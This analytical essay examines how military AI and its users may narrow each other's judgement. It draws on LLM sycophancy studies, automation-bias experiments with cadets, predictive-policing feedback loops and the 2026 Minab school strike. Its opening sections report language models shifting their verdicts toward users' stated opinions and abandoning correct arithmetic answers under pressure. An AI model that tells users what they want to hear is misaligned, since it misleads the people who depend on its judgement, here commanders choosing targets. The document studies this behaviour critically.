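In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) isolated the effect of a single user remark on a model's judgment. Eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged whether the narrator of each of 240 short stories had acted wrongly. The user then added one line, and the model answered again. The researchers compared the second answers with those from conversations that were identical except for that line.

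The models differed in which kind of pressure from the user affected them most. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without the remark. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering another, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A model's rank on one kind of pressure barely predicted its rank on the other.

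Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. In Huang and Zhang's test, the effect of mild questioning fell from 15 points in the older model to 4 in the newer one, but the effect of a stated opinion rose from 3 points to more than 25. The difference matters to anyone buying a model for military use, because a general who tells the model what he thinks is stating an opinion.

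The effect was also much stronger where a model was unsure. Huang and Zhang had asked each question 21 times beforehand, and a contrary opinion moved the models about 40 points more on questions where their answers had split than on those where all 21 agreed. Sonnet 5 shifted by 92 points on ten questions where its answers had split. The question about the lorry is of this kind, as are most questions on which a commander needs a second opinion. But Claude Opus 5 hardly moved on any question, so a model can be unsure without being easily swayed.

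The stories have no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily worse. Huang and Zhang also tested arithmetic, where answers can be checked. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working.

### Whether the user's rank matters

A model might defer more to a general than to a lieutenant, but the evidence is mixed. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small open models medical questions with hints towards a wrong answer. The models followed the hints more when the supposed source was more expert. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that claims of expertise made GPT-5.4 yield more on economics questions, but mainly when it was uncertain.

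*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The models it tested agreed with users' mistaken opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed, and opinions phrased as "I believe" swayed them more than those phrased as "they believe". In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that read images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave way to an appeal to authority 52 percent of the time and to a plain statement 60 percent of the time. A captain who tells the software what he thinks may therefore bias its answer about as much as a general would. Researchers could easily test this with military ranks, but no such test appears to be public.

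### Automation bias among West Point cadets

A sycophantic answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young members of the public from nine countries who had attended university. The cadets took part in May 2025 and the public in 2022.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

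In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. Neither factor had much effect on the public's answers.

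Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups discounted good advice more than they accepted bad. That conclusion is doubtful because of how the trials seem to have been counted. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which should give about 524 trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so their total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

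The finding on wrong advice is more solid but hard to extend to a headquarters at war. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 percent right during practice compared with the public's 52 percent, although the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys. Most importantly, everyone gave an answer before receiving the advice, whereas Maven can put its yellow box on the picture before the analyst has looked at it. The study also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a launcher because the software had not marked it.

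Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe it as a case in which the ship's combat system had the right information but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

### What officials told Defense One

In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users' judgement. The article is based on a few interviews. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, said users must remain able to critique what AI shows them. An unnamed former senior official who had helped deploy AI in combat thought the pace of deployment might explain the lack of safeguards. He also said the pressure to find targets grows about two weeks into a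 war, as staffs work through their initial target list. Automation bias would do the most damage then, because the new targets have had the least scrutiny.

Defense One also described two civilian studies. Researchers at Wharton found that people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, and called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident but no more accurate.

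*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026), by two instructors at the US Army's staff college, argues from Aristotle that judgement comes from practice, so officers who repeatedly defer to a machine will get worse at judging. The instructors think this damage could accumulate even if the software is usually right. They don't measure it, and a tool that took over routine work could also leave officers more time to practise on hard cases.

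### Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement

Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, combines these tendencies into one hypothesis. He is a retired Indian naval commander who founded an AI company, and he describes a loop with five stages:

1. *Doctrine input.* Planners build assumptions into a system, for example that an enemy will behave as it has before. The system treats them as settled facts.
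2. *Training.* The model learns from historical data that reflect the same assumptions, so its results appear to confirm them.
3. *Filtered output.* The model can produce unlikely scenarios, but they get low confidence scores and may end up in an annex.
4. *Reinforcement.* Commanders in a hurry accept outputs that fit doctrine, because only a departure from doctrine needs a justification. Their acceptance strengthens the original assumptions.
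5. *Attention-gating failure.* The software ranks scenarios by confidence, relevance and fit with what the user wants, and the unexpected ones never reach the people who decide.

Srivatsan adds that sycophancy can amplify the effect, since a model that detects a preference for air strikes may offer more of them and fewer alternatives. His third and fifth stages overlap, because in both the software marks down unlikely scenarios and commanders don't see them. His most useful claim is that the missing scenario usually exists somewhere in the system. An armed force could check this after a surprise by searching its annexes.

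### His evidence from the Iran war

Srivatsan says four episodes from the 2026 war validate his hypothesis. One is the strike on the Minab school, which he attributes to outdated imagery. The other three depend on the output planners received from AI systems, and his references contain little information about that output.

Srivatsan writes that AI suggested about 42 targets an hour at Central Command and that the human operator became "a rubber stamp". He cites several sources for the figure, including a Washington Post report on Maven in the Iran campaign, but the conclusion about the operator is inference. He doesn't say how many people reviewed the targets. One person would have about 86 seconds for each target, while 20 people sharing the work would have almost half an hour.

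He also writes that AI gave a low probability to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and to Iran's attacks on the Gulf states. The works he cites for this either document the disruption or concern other matters, such as Israeli software used in Gaza. At least two appeared before the war, so they can't show what a model predicted about it. His source for the claim that planning tools labeled other outcomes "Low Confidence" and moved them to annexes is a Cato Institute commentary on the war as a strategic failure. The AI outputs are not public. The table of briefings in which AI understates the Hormuz risk is his own illustration.

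According to reporting on the war, warnings that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz reached President Trump. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that American war games had predicted for years that Iran would close the strait after a major attack. General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, told Trump the same in several briefings, according to Newser's *Top General Warned of Strait Closure Before War* (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal. Trump acknowledged the risk but expected Iran to capitulate first. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that her agencies had long predicted Iran would use the strait as leverage (The Washington Times, 2026).

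The account from CNN's sources fits Srivatsan better. They said that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had not fully anticipated the closure, despite old contingency plans for it (Rediff's *Trump underestimated Iran's Strait of Hormuz trump card* (2026)). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Pentagon planning also concentrated on mines, while Iran relied mainly on missiles and cheap drones. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, judged that nobody had expected the speed and intensity of the attacks on Gulf states. Planners may therefore have prepared for an outdated version of the right scenario. That would be narrowing, but it could have happened without any software, and none of these accounts attributes it to AI.

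### Epistemological lock-in

Compound Security Unlocked's *The Knowledge Trap*, an essay on AI and wargaming, describes a slower process that it calls epistemological lock-in. Institutions keep reproducing inherited assumptions about strategy until people struggle to recognise or even imagine alternatives. History shapes doctrine, which shapes wargames. The games produce data, and AI trained on that data then influences the next doctrine.

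The essay's main example is a wargame in which tank losses change with every move but the population's trust in its government stays fixed. Players learn to focus on tank losses. A model trained on many such games would learn the same priorities, and would get better at predicting battles without learning when winning them achieves anything.

Srivatsan's missing scenario is in an annex. Under lock-in, nobody has written the scenario because the form has no space for it, so searching the annexes or using a less sycophantic model wouldn't help. The COA-GPT planner had a small version of this problem, since its template left hardly any way to keep tanks in reserve.

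The essay gives no measurements, and its broad claim is hard to test because every institution overlooks some ideas. It also acknowledges that AI could help people question old assumptions. Researchers could test a narrower version of the claim by adding civilian trust to a wargame and seeing whether officers, or models trained on the results, choose different plans.

### A collection loop in numbers

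Records can reinforce themselves even without an LLM or timid staff. Suppose that two districts, north and south, have the same number of launchers, and that one in ten drone flights over either district finds a launcher. In the first month, a commander happens to send 60 flights north and 40 south, and they find six launchers in the north and four in the south.

If the commander divides next month's flights according to past finds, he will again send 60 north and 40 south, and the finds will on average keep the same 60-to-40 split indefinitely. If he sends every flight to whichever district has more past finds, the new data will include nothing from the south.

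| Month | Total finds, north and south, if flights follow past finds | Total finds, north and south, if all later flights go to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| 2 | 12 and 8 | 16 and 4 |
| 3 | 18 and 12 | 26 and 4 |
| 10 | 60 and 40 | 96 and 4 |

By the tenth month, 96 percent of the finds under the second policy are in the north, and an analyst could cite a hundred confirmed launchers as evidence that the north is where the enemy keeps them.

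The argument comes from research on predictive policing, where software sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated one such program in Oakland and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved why this happens. They modelled the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Each day the police draw a ball, visit the area it stands for, return the ball, and add another of its colour if they find a crime.

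Even when the two areas are equally active, the system does not converge on an equal split. The long-run share of northern balls is random and depends on how many northern and southern balls the urn held at the start. If it started with six northern balls and four southern ones, the north has about a 75 percent chance of being ahead in the long run.

If the areas differ even slightly, such as crime on 10 percent of visits to one and 11 percent of visits to the other, the busier area eventually gets all the patrols. In this model, however, the ratio between those two areas doubles only after the busier one's records have grown about 2,000-fold, which would take longer than most wars last. A commander who sends every patrol to the area with the most recorded crime reaches the same result in a month.

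Ensign and colleagues found that deleting old records at a steady rate did not stop the runaway feedback, because the new records had the same bias. Correcting for how often the police had looked did stop it. In the drone example, six finds in 60 flights and four in 40 both come to 10 percent, so the difference disappears. To make this correction, an armed force has to record the flights that found nothing. It also has to send some flights to the south, since no calculation can estimate activity in a place that nobody visits.

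War differs from the urn in ways that could weaken the loop or make it more dangerous. If the commander destroys the launchers he finds, he will find fewer and fewer in the north until none are left. If the enemy notices where the drones fly, it will move its launchers south, and the records will be most misleading when the south has become the greater threat.

### Which links have evidence

There is little field evidence of a runaway feedback loop in policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore and found that they became more concentrated over about a year. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues found in 2018 that the ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did, but they did not look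 for gradual drift in the records.

The best evidence of a complete feedback loop between people and a model comes from a psychology laboratory. In a 2024 study, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. People answered "sad" slightly too often, 53 percent of the time. A model trained on their answers answered "sad" 65 percent of the time, and new participants who saw the model's answers became more likely to answer "sad" themselves.

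Language models can also narrow when they learn from their own output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each model trains on text generated by the previous one, rare cases disappear first. Other researchers found that keeping the original human data in the training set largely prevents this.

No public study has traced a military system's outputs into its later training data. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that commanders may come to judge a strike's effects through the same data systems that led them to order it. They present no data to support this, but Maven could allow it because it can store damage assessments as well as targets.

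| Link in the loop | Laboratory or simulation | Field |
|---|---|---|
| A model shifts towards its user's opinion | Shown in current models (Huang and Zhang; Pulipaka and colleagues) | Shown in civilian conversations |
| A user accepts a wrong output | Shown, less often in cadets than in the public (Kahn and colleagues) | No public measurements of officers at work |
| Software leaves unlikely scenarios to an annex | Only plausible | Only plausible; contradicted for Hormuz |
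| Collection follows past finds and distorts the records | Proved in a model and simulated (Ensign and colleagues) | Little evidence from policing, none from armed forces |
| Outputs become training data and narrow the next model | Shown with faces and text | No public military case |

Each link could therefore be real without the whole loop operating in any headquarters. The links may also be weaker when combined, because a staff that rejects most bad outputs will pass few of them on to the next model.

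### What breaks the loop

A surprise can break this cycle. A missile launched from the southern district would enter the records without a drone flight. But people have to connect the surprise with the forecast that missed it. Landay, Stewart and Banco (2026) reported that after Iran attacked the Gulf states, Trump said even the greatest experts had not expected it. One of their sources said that American intelligence agencies had warned that Iran could retaliate against allies in the region. An institution that remembers a surprise as unforeseeable has no reason to look for the people who predicted it.

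Outside data are a milder correction. In Ensign and colleagues' model, residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. If two areas are equally active and their residents report crimes at the same rate, a steady flow of reports eventually returns the records to an even split. If one area is twice as active as the other, it should have 67 percent of the records. It ends up with 73 percent when reports and crimes found by patrols are weighted equally, and 100 percent when only patrols supply the data. The reports must be independent of the patrols, however, and in a war a district may send few reports because it has no phone network.

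Staff turnover brings in people who have no stake in last year's forecast. In 1991 the organisational theorist James March modelled a group whose members learn from its official beliefs while those beliefs slowly adjust to those of its best-informed members. Moderate turnover made the official beliefs more accurate when members learned quickly, because without newcomers the group soon agreed on everything, but turnover made them less accurate when members learned slowly. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the official beliefs already. They can contribute this knowledge only until they adopt the official view, and a new officer who can ask an LLM for headquarters' view of the northern district may adopt it on her first day.

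## The Minab school strike: a correction that never reached the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. American records still described the building as part of a naval base, although an American analyst had noticed and recorded changes there seven years earlier. Most of what is known about the American side comes from unnamed officials, so this account may change if the Pentagon publishes its investigation.

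### How a naval building became a school

The building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has collected the evidence that it had become a school. NPR concluded from satellite images that Iran walled the building off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the building's coloured walls were visible in satellite images by 2018, and that images from the months before the strike showed playground markings. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

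In 2019 the analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Zerkalo.az's *Bloomberg* (2026) credits Bloomberg with discovering the note. The analyst's exact words aren't public, so we don't know whether the note said "this is now a school" or only that someone had built a wall, which a busy reader could have ignored.

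Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but none of them updated the database. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and coloured paint were already there, so the age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation. Someone who has read that a building is a naval facility may see a wall and bright paint without questioning that description.

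### The official database and its late replacement

The official record is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates for the Minab strike from outdated DIA data.

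The problems go beyond Minab. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, according to The Decoder, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The DIA's planned replacement for MIDB, a more automated system called MARS (the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System), is years behind schedule. A DIA spokesperson did not directly address the flaws or the delay, but spoke generally about the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

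A single official record helps prevent two staffs from holding different coordinates for the same bunker, or from removing a real missile site from the list because of an unverified rumour. But official status also gives an old entry an advantage over a newer observation. A planner can use the entry without further justification, while anyone who doubts it has to find the right office and persuade someone to change it.

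MARS might have prevented the mistake, but only if it had incorporated the tool that held the 2019 note and someone had then resolved the conflict between the two records. Just moving the old entries into a newer system would have preserved the error.

### The checks before the strike

The Minab compound was probably a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance rather than one that appears during the fighting. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with former military leaders. Central Command keeps a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the last day or two before an attack, reviewers check the targets again and, if something seems odd, can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images in detail. It is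 unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

American doctrine also includes target vetting, a procedure for checking whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is separate from validation, which determines whether striking the target would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. A lawyer can correctly advise that a naval base is a lawful target without knowing that the targeted building is no longer part of one.

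Vetting is optional, but one former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but no public account establishes whether that review included vetting.

Cohen reports that critical databases also contained more general warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

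This warning was weaker than the analyst's note. A label marking a record as old gives a reason to check it, but not to think that the building has changed. If half the entries on the list carried such a label, it would not have singled out Minab. Still, checking would not have taken much work. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending half an hour on a recent image of each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 analysts. Central Command's full list was presumably longer, but planners had years to work through it.

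The number of reviews is also a poor measure of how thorough they were, because reviewers who all start from the same database entry tend to share its mistakes.

### The strike and the number of dead

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the provincial governor said the strike came at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Witnesses quoted by Airwars put it half an hour later. One mother said the school rang her at 11:08 to say classes were over. A teacher who survived was in the yard with her pupils when the first missile hit, at about 11:16, and a second struck less than a minute later. Staff had moved some of the children to the prayer room for safety, and a missile hit that room too. Many parents said they had half an hour's warning or less.

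Munitions experts identified fragments photographed at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel is known to have. Bellingcat also verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the IRGC compound while smoke was already rising near the school.

Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people died, including 123 to 125 children, and has the names of 157 of them. In April, the local prosecutor reported 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Earlier, less detailed counts were higher. Cohen cites an Iranian state media count of 168 children and 14 adults, and American newspapers commonly reported at least 175 deaths. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first, which may be why the early totals differ.

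The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, and by the prosecutor's count 73 of the dead pupils were boys, but most English-language reports call it a girls' school. That mistake is harmless compared with the one in the target database, but it spread in a similar way, as people copied an earlier description of the building.

### The unpublished investigation

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. Cohen's sources said that within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless said that Iran had probably done it.

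An officer from outside Central Command then led a separate investigation. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). At the same hearing he said the incident correlated with an American strike, but he did not accept responsibility. Airwars quotes him calling the site "the girl's school that is an active IRGC base", though he may have meant the compound next door.

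In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers had formally demanded the findings. An American official told Cohen that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Trump said that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, said the report had by then been nearly finished for months. O'Connor found that it was still unpublished on 26 November.

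Central Command has also restricted access to the findings within the military. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could read what the investigators learned, although it might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. An investigation may need to protect witnesses, but a two-page warning about entries in MIDB would not have needed to name them.

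### Whether AI contributed

People who knew about the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. AI was mostly used to help find unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was neither. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officials speaking to the New York Times in March also blamed "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

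Other accounts give AI a larger role. O'Connor's summary of press reports lists over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Arms Control Association calls AI's role unclear, but also writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. According to The Decoder, earlier reports said that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for the language model, scanning and summarising documents.

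These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have generated the strike list by selecting and ranking entries that people had put in the database long before, including the false description of the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues similarly that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. If planners could prepare ten times as many strikes with the same number of reviewers, each target would get a tenth of the attention, even if the software made no mistakes of its own.

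This kind of error is older than the technology. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved to the bombed site in 1996, but the databases officers used to check for protected buildings still showed its old address. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and made calls about it but failed to stop the strike. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) points to two later American strikes, one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one on a misidentified group there in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

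The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is harder to assess. Software that compared the target list with online maps and business listings might well have flagged the school. But the military was already using AI on a large scale that morning, and either nobody had given it that task or it failed. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. There is also little past evidence to draw on. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

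### Which causes the evidence supports

The poor links between systems are the best-supported explanation. Nobody has publicly disputed that the note existed or that it was in a tool that did not feed the target database. The database's official status also mattered, because it gave planners less reason to look elsewhere. But connecting the tool would not have been enough by itself. Later reviewers apparently had the building in view and still left the entry unchanged, so the process for correcting the record had failed too.

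Haste is a good explanation for the last few days before the strike. Cohen's two sources link it directly to the bypassed warnings, though they are anonymous and may have wanted to blame their superiors. But haste does not explain why the database had been wrong since at least 2016, in peacetime, when nobody was rushing.

The case that staff cuts contributed is plausible but less direct. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for reducing civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. Their judgement covers many operations and is not a finding about Minab, but mapping civilians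 around a target should reveal a school. The shortage of targeting specialists predates the cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that the field had declined during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

No public evidence shows that anyone ignored the analyst because of rank. Published accounts don't give the analyst's rank or describe an argument with a supervisor, and according to them the note never reached the commanders. In the Israeli case of 2023, by contrast, a colonel read an analyst's warning and rejected it. If Cohen's sources are right, rank mattered later at Minab, because senior commanders had the authority to go ahead despite the warnings about old data. The reviewers who left the entry unchanged may have lacked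 permission to edit it, or may not have wanted to contradict whoever had written it, but nobody has reported either.

There is no public evidence that secrecy kept the note out of MIDB either. Databases sometimes stay separate because they hold information at different classification levels, and sometimes because nobody has paid to connect them. No official has said which applied here. Most of the facts that would have saved the school were publicly available online. The case for secrecy as a cause is much stronger for the period after the strike, when Central Command restricted what its own officers could learn from it.

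### What changed in Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Planners also get more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near a target, and stricter procedures require them to update information on planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

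These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly. They will also produce false alarms. Say a list of 1,000 targets includes five buildings that have become civilian, and the software flags four of those five and 5 percent of the rest. It will raise about 54 flags, of which only four are right:

5 × 0.8 + 995 × 0.05 ≈ 54.

Checking all 54 at half an hour each would take about 27 hours, which is little time to spend protecting four buildings full of people. But a reviewer who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next flag without looking, and commanders in a hurry reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings. The Pentagon hasn't published the new system's error rates or said whether a flag stops a strike until someone has resolved it.

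Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. This restriction is sensible up to a point, because if software could rewrite the official record based on public information, an enemy could protect a missile depot by giving it a fake school website. But it also means that an analyst could see a flag in Maven and take the building off that day's list without correcting its MIDB entry. Another headquarters using that entry, or the same headquarters a year later, would then start with the wrong description. The analyst in 2019 had much the same problem, since the correct observation was in one system and the record in another was never corrected.

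### Srivatsan's hypothesis

Minab fits part of Srivatsan's theory that military AI and its users reinforce each other's assumptions. The possibility missing from the target list did exist somewhere in the institution's records. The school would also stay on the list unless someone noticed the change and acted to remove it.

The mechanism was different, however. The alternative was in a separate tool rather than an annex, and there is no public account of a model scoring it. There is also no evidence that a model's output was biased toward what commanders wanted to hear, or that it went back into the database and reinforced the original error. The old entry remained because nobody changed it, which could also have happened with a card index.

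If the reports of over-reliance on AI are right, they support one part of Srivatsan's theory, that people accept a machine's output too readily. The investigators may know more. Maven's logs could show whether the warning about old data was visible on the planners' screens, how long each reviewer spent reviewing the site, and whether any software rated the building's description as reliable. A high rating based only on the official entry would be real evidence for his theory.

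## How narrowing can be measured and reduced

Measuring epistemic narrowing takes two numbers, one for the variety in what reached the commander and one for the variety in what the institution had. A simple measure of variety comes from information theory. Work out what share *p* of a briefing's material comes from each source, and calculate the Shannon entropy of those shares:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

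The effective number of sources is then *e*^*H*. Four sources that each supply a quarter of the material count as four. If one supplies 70 percent and the other three supply 10 percent each, *H* is about 0.94 and the briefing has about 2.6 effective sources. If the files on the grain depot contain six effective sources, the briefing has lost more than half their variety, although some of what it lost may have been worthless. The same formula can count hypotheses, using the share of the briefing that discusses each one.

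This count doesn't show whether four outlets are repeating one report. Suppose the main source and two of the smaller ones took the building's identity from the same database entry. The shares by origin are then 90 and 10 percent, and the effective number falls to 1.4. This correction is possible only if the system records where each claim began.

Sources with separate origins can still make the same mistakes. If *k* sources have errors with an average correlation of *r*, a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish puts their worth at

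*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent sources. Nine sources whose errors correlate at 0.39 are worth about 2.2. This is a better measure of independence than entropy, but it requires a set of past questions with known answers, which many intelligence offices don't have.

### Swapping ranks and removing sources

Testers can measure how a detail about a source affects a system's recommendation by changing only that detail and running the system again. In a rank-swap test, they could make two copies of each of 200 old reports, identical except that a colonel signed one and a corporal the other, and count the pairs in which the recommendation differs. Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so the testers also need to run identical pairs for comparison. If the recommendation differs in 36 of the 200 pairs when the rank differs and in 12 when the copies are identical,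 rank probably explains about 24 of the differences, or 12 percent of the pairs.

Some effect of rank may be justified. If colonels are right 80 percent of the time and corporals 70 percent, and the odds are otherwise even, then replacing a corporal's name with a colonel's should raise the system's estimate from 70 to 80 percent. A system that raises it to 95 gives colonels much more weight than their record justifies. Testers can swap agencies too, but they should do it subject by subject, since the Energy Department's name deserved extra weight on centrifuges in 2002 and wouldn't on drones. The test also works on staff officers, as long as each sees only one version.

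In a source-removal test, testers delete a source and check whether the recommendation changes. If deleting the junior analyst's comment about pipe leaves the recommendation and its stated confidence unchanged, the system probably didn't use the comment. Testers have to delete everything with the same origin, because deleting only one of Curveball's almost 100 reports would have changed nothing.

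Deleting one copy is still a good check for double counting. In the earlier example of three reports of a launcher, a system that mistakes copies for independent reports puts the chance at 88 percent with all three reports and 64 percent after one copy is deleted. A system that recognises copies gives 31 percent in both cases.

The test can miss important sources. If two independent reports would each justify a strike, deleting only one would not change the recommendation. Deleting sources in pairs would catch this, but Maven has so many feeds that testing every pair is practical only for a sample of recommendations.

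### Scoring forecasts and dissents

Neither test shows whether a recommendation is right. To find that out, somebody has to record probabilities and compare them with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many forecasts. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

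A dissent needs its own probability, recorded at the same time as the majority's. Suppose that on ten lorries the majority puts the chance of a launcher at 80 percent and one analyst puts it at 30, and that six turn out to be launchers. The scores are

majority: 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28

dissenter: 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33

average of the two (55 percent): 0.6 × 0.45² + 0.4 × 0.55² ≈ 0.24.

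The dissenter did worse than the majority, but combining her view with theirs would have done better than either alone. An office that compared only how often each side was right would have stopped listening to her. As with labels, scores based only on the places an officer chose to inspect will overstate that officer's accuracy, so some inspections have to be random.

### Sincere and assigned dissenters

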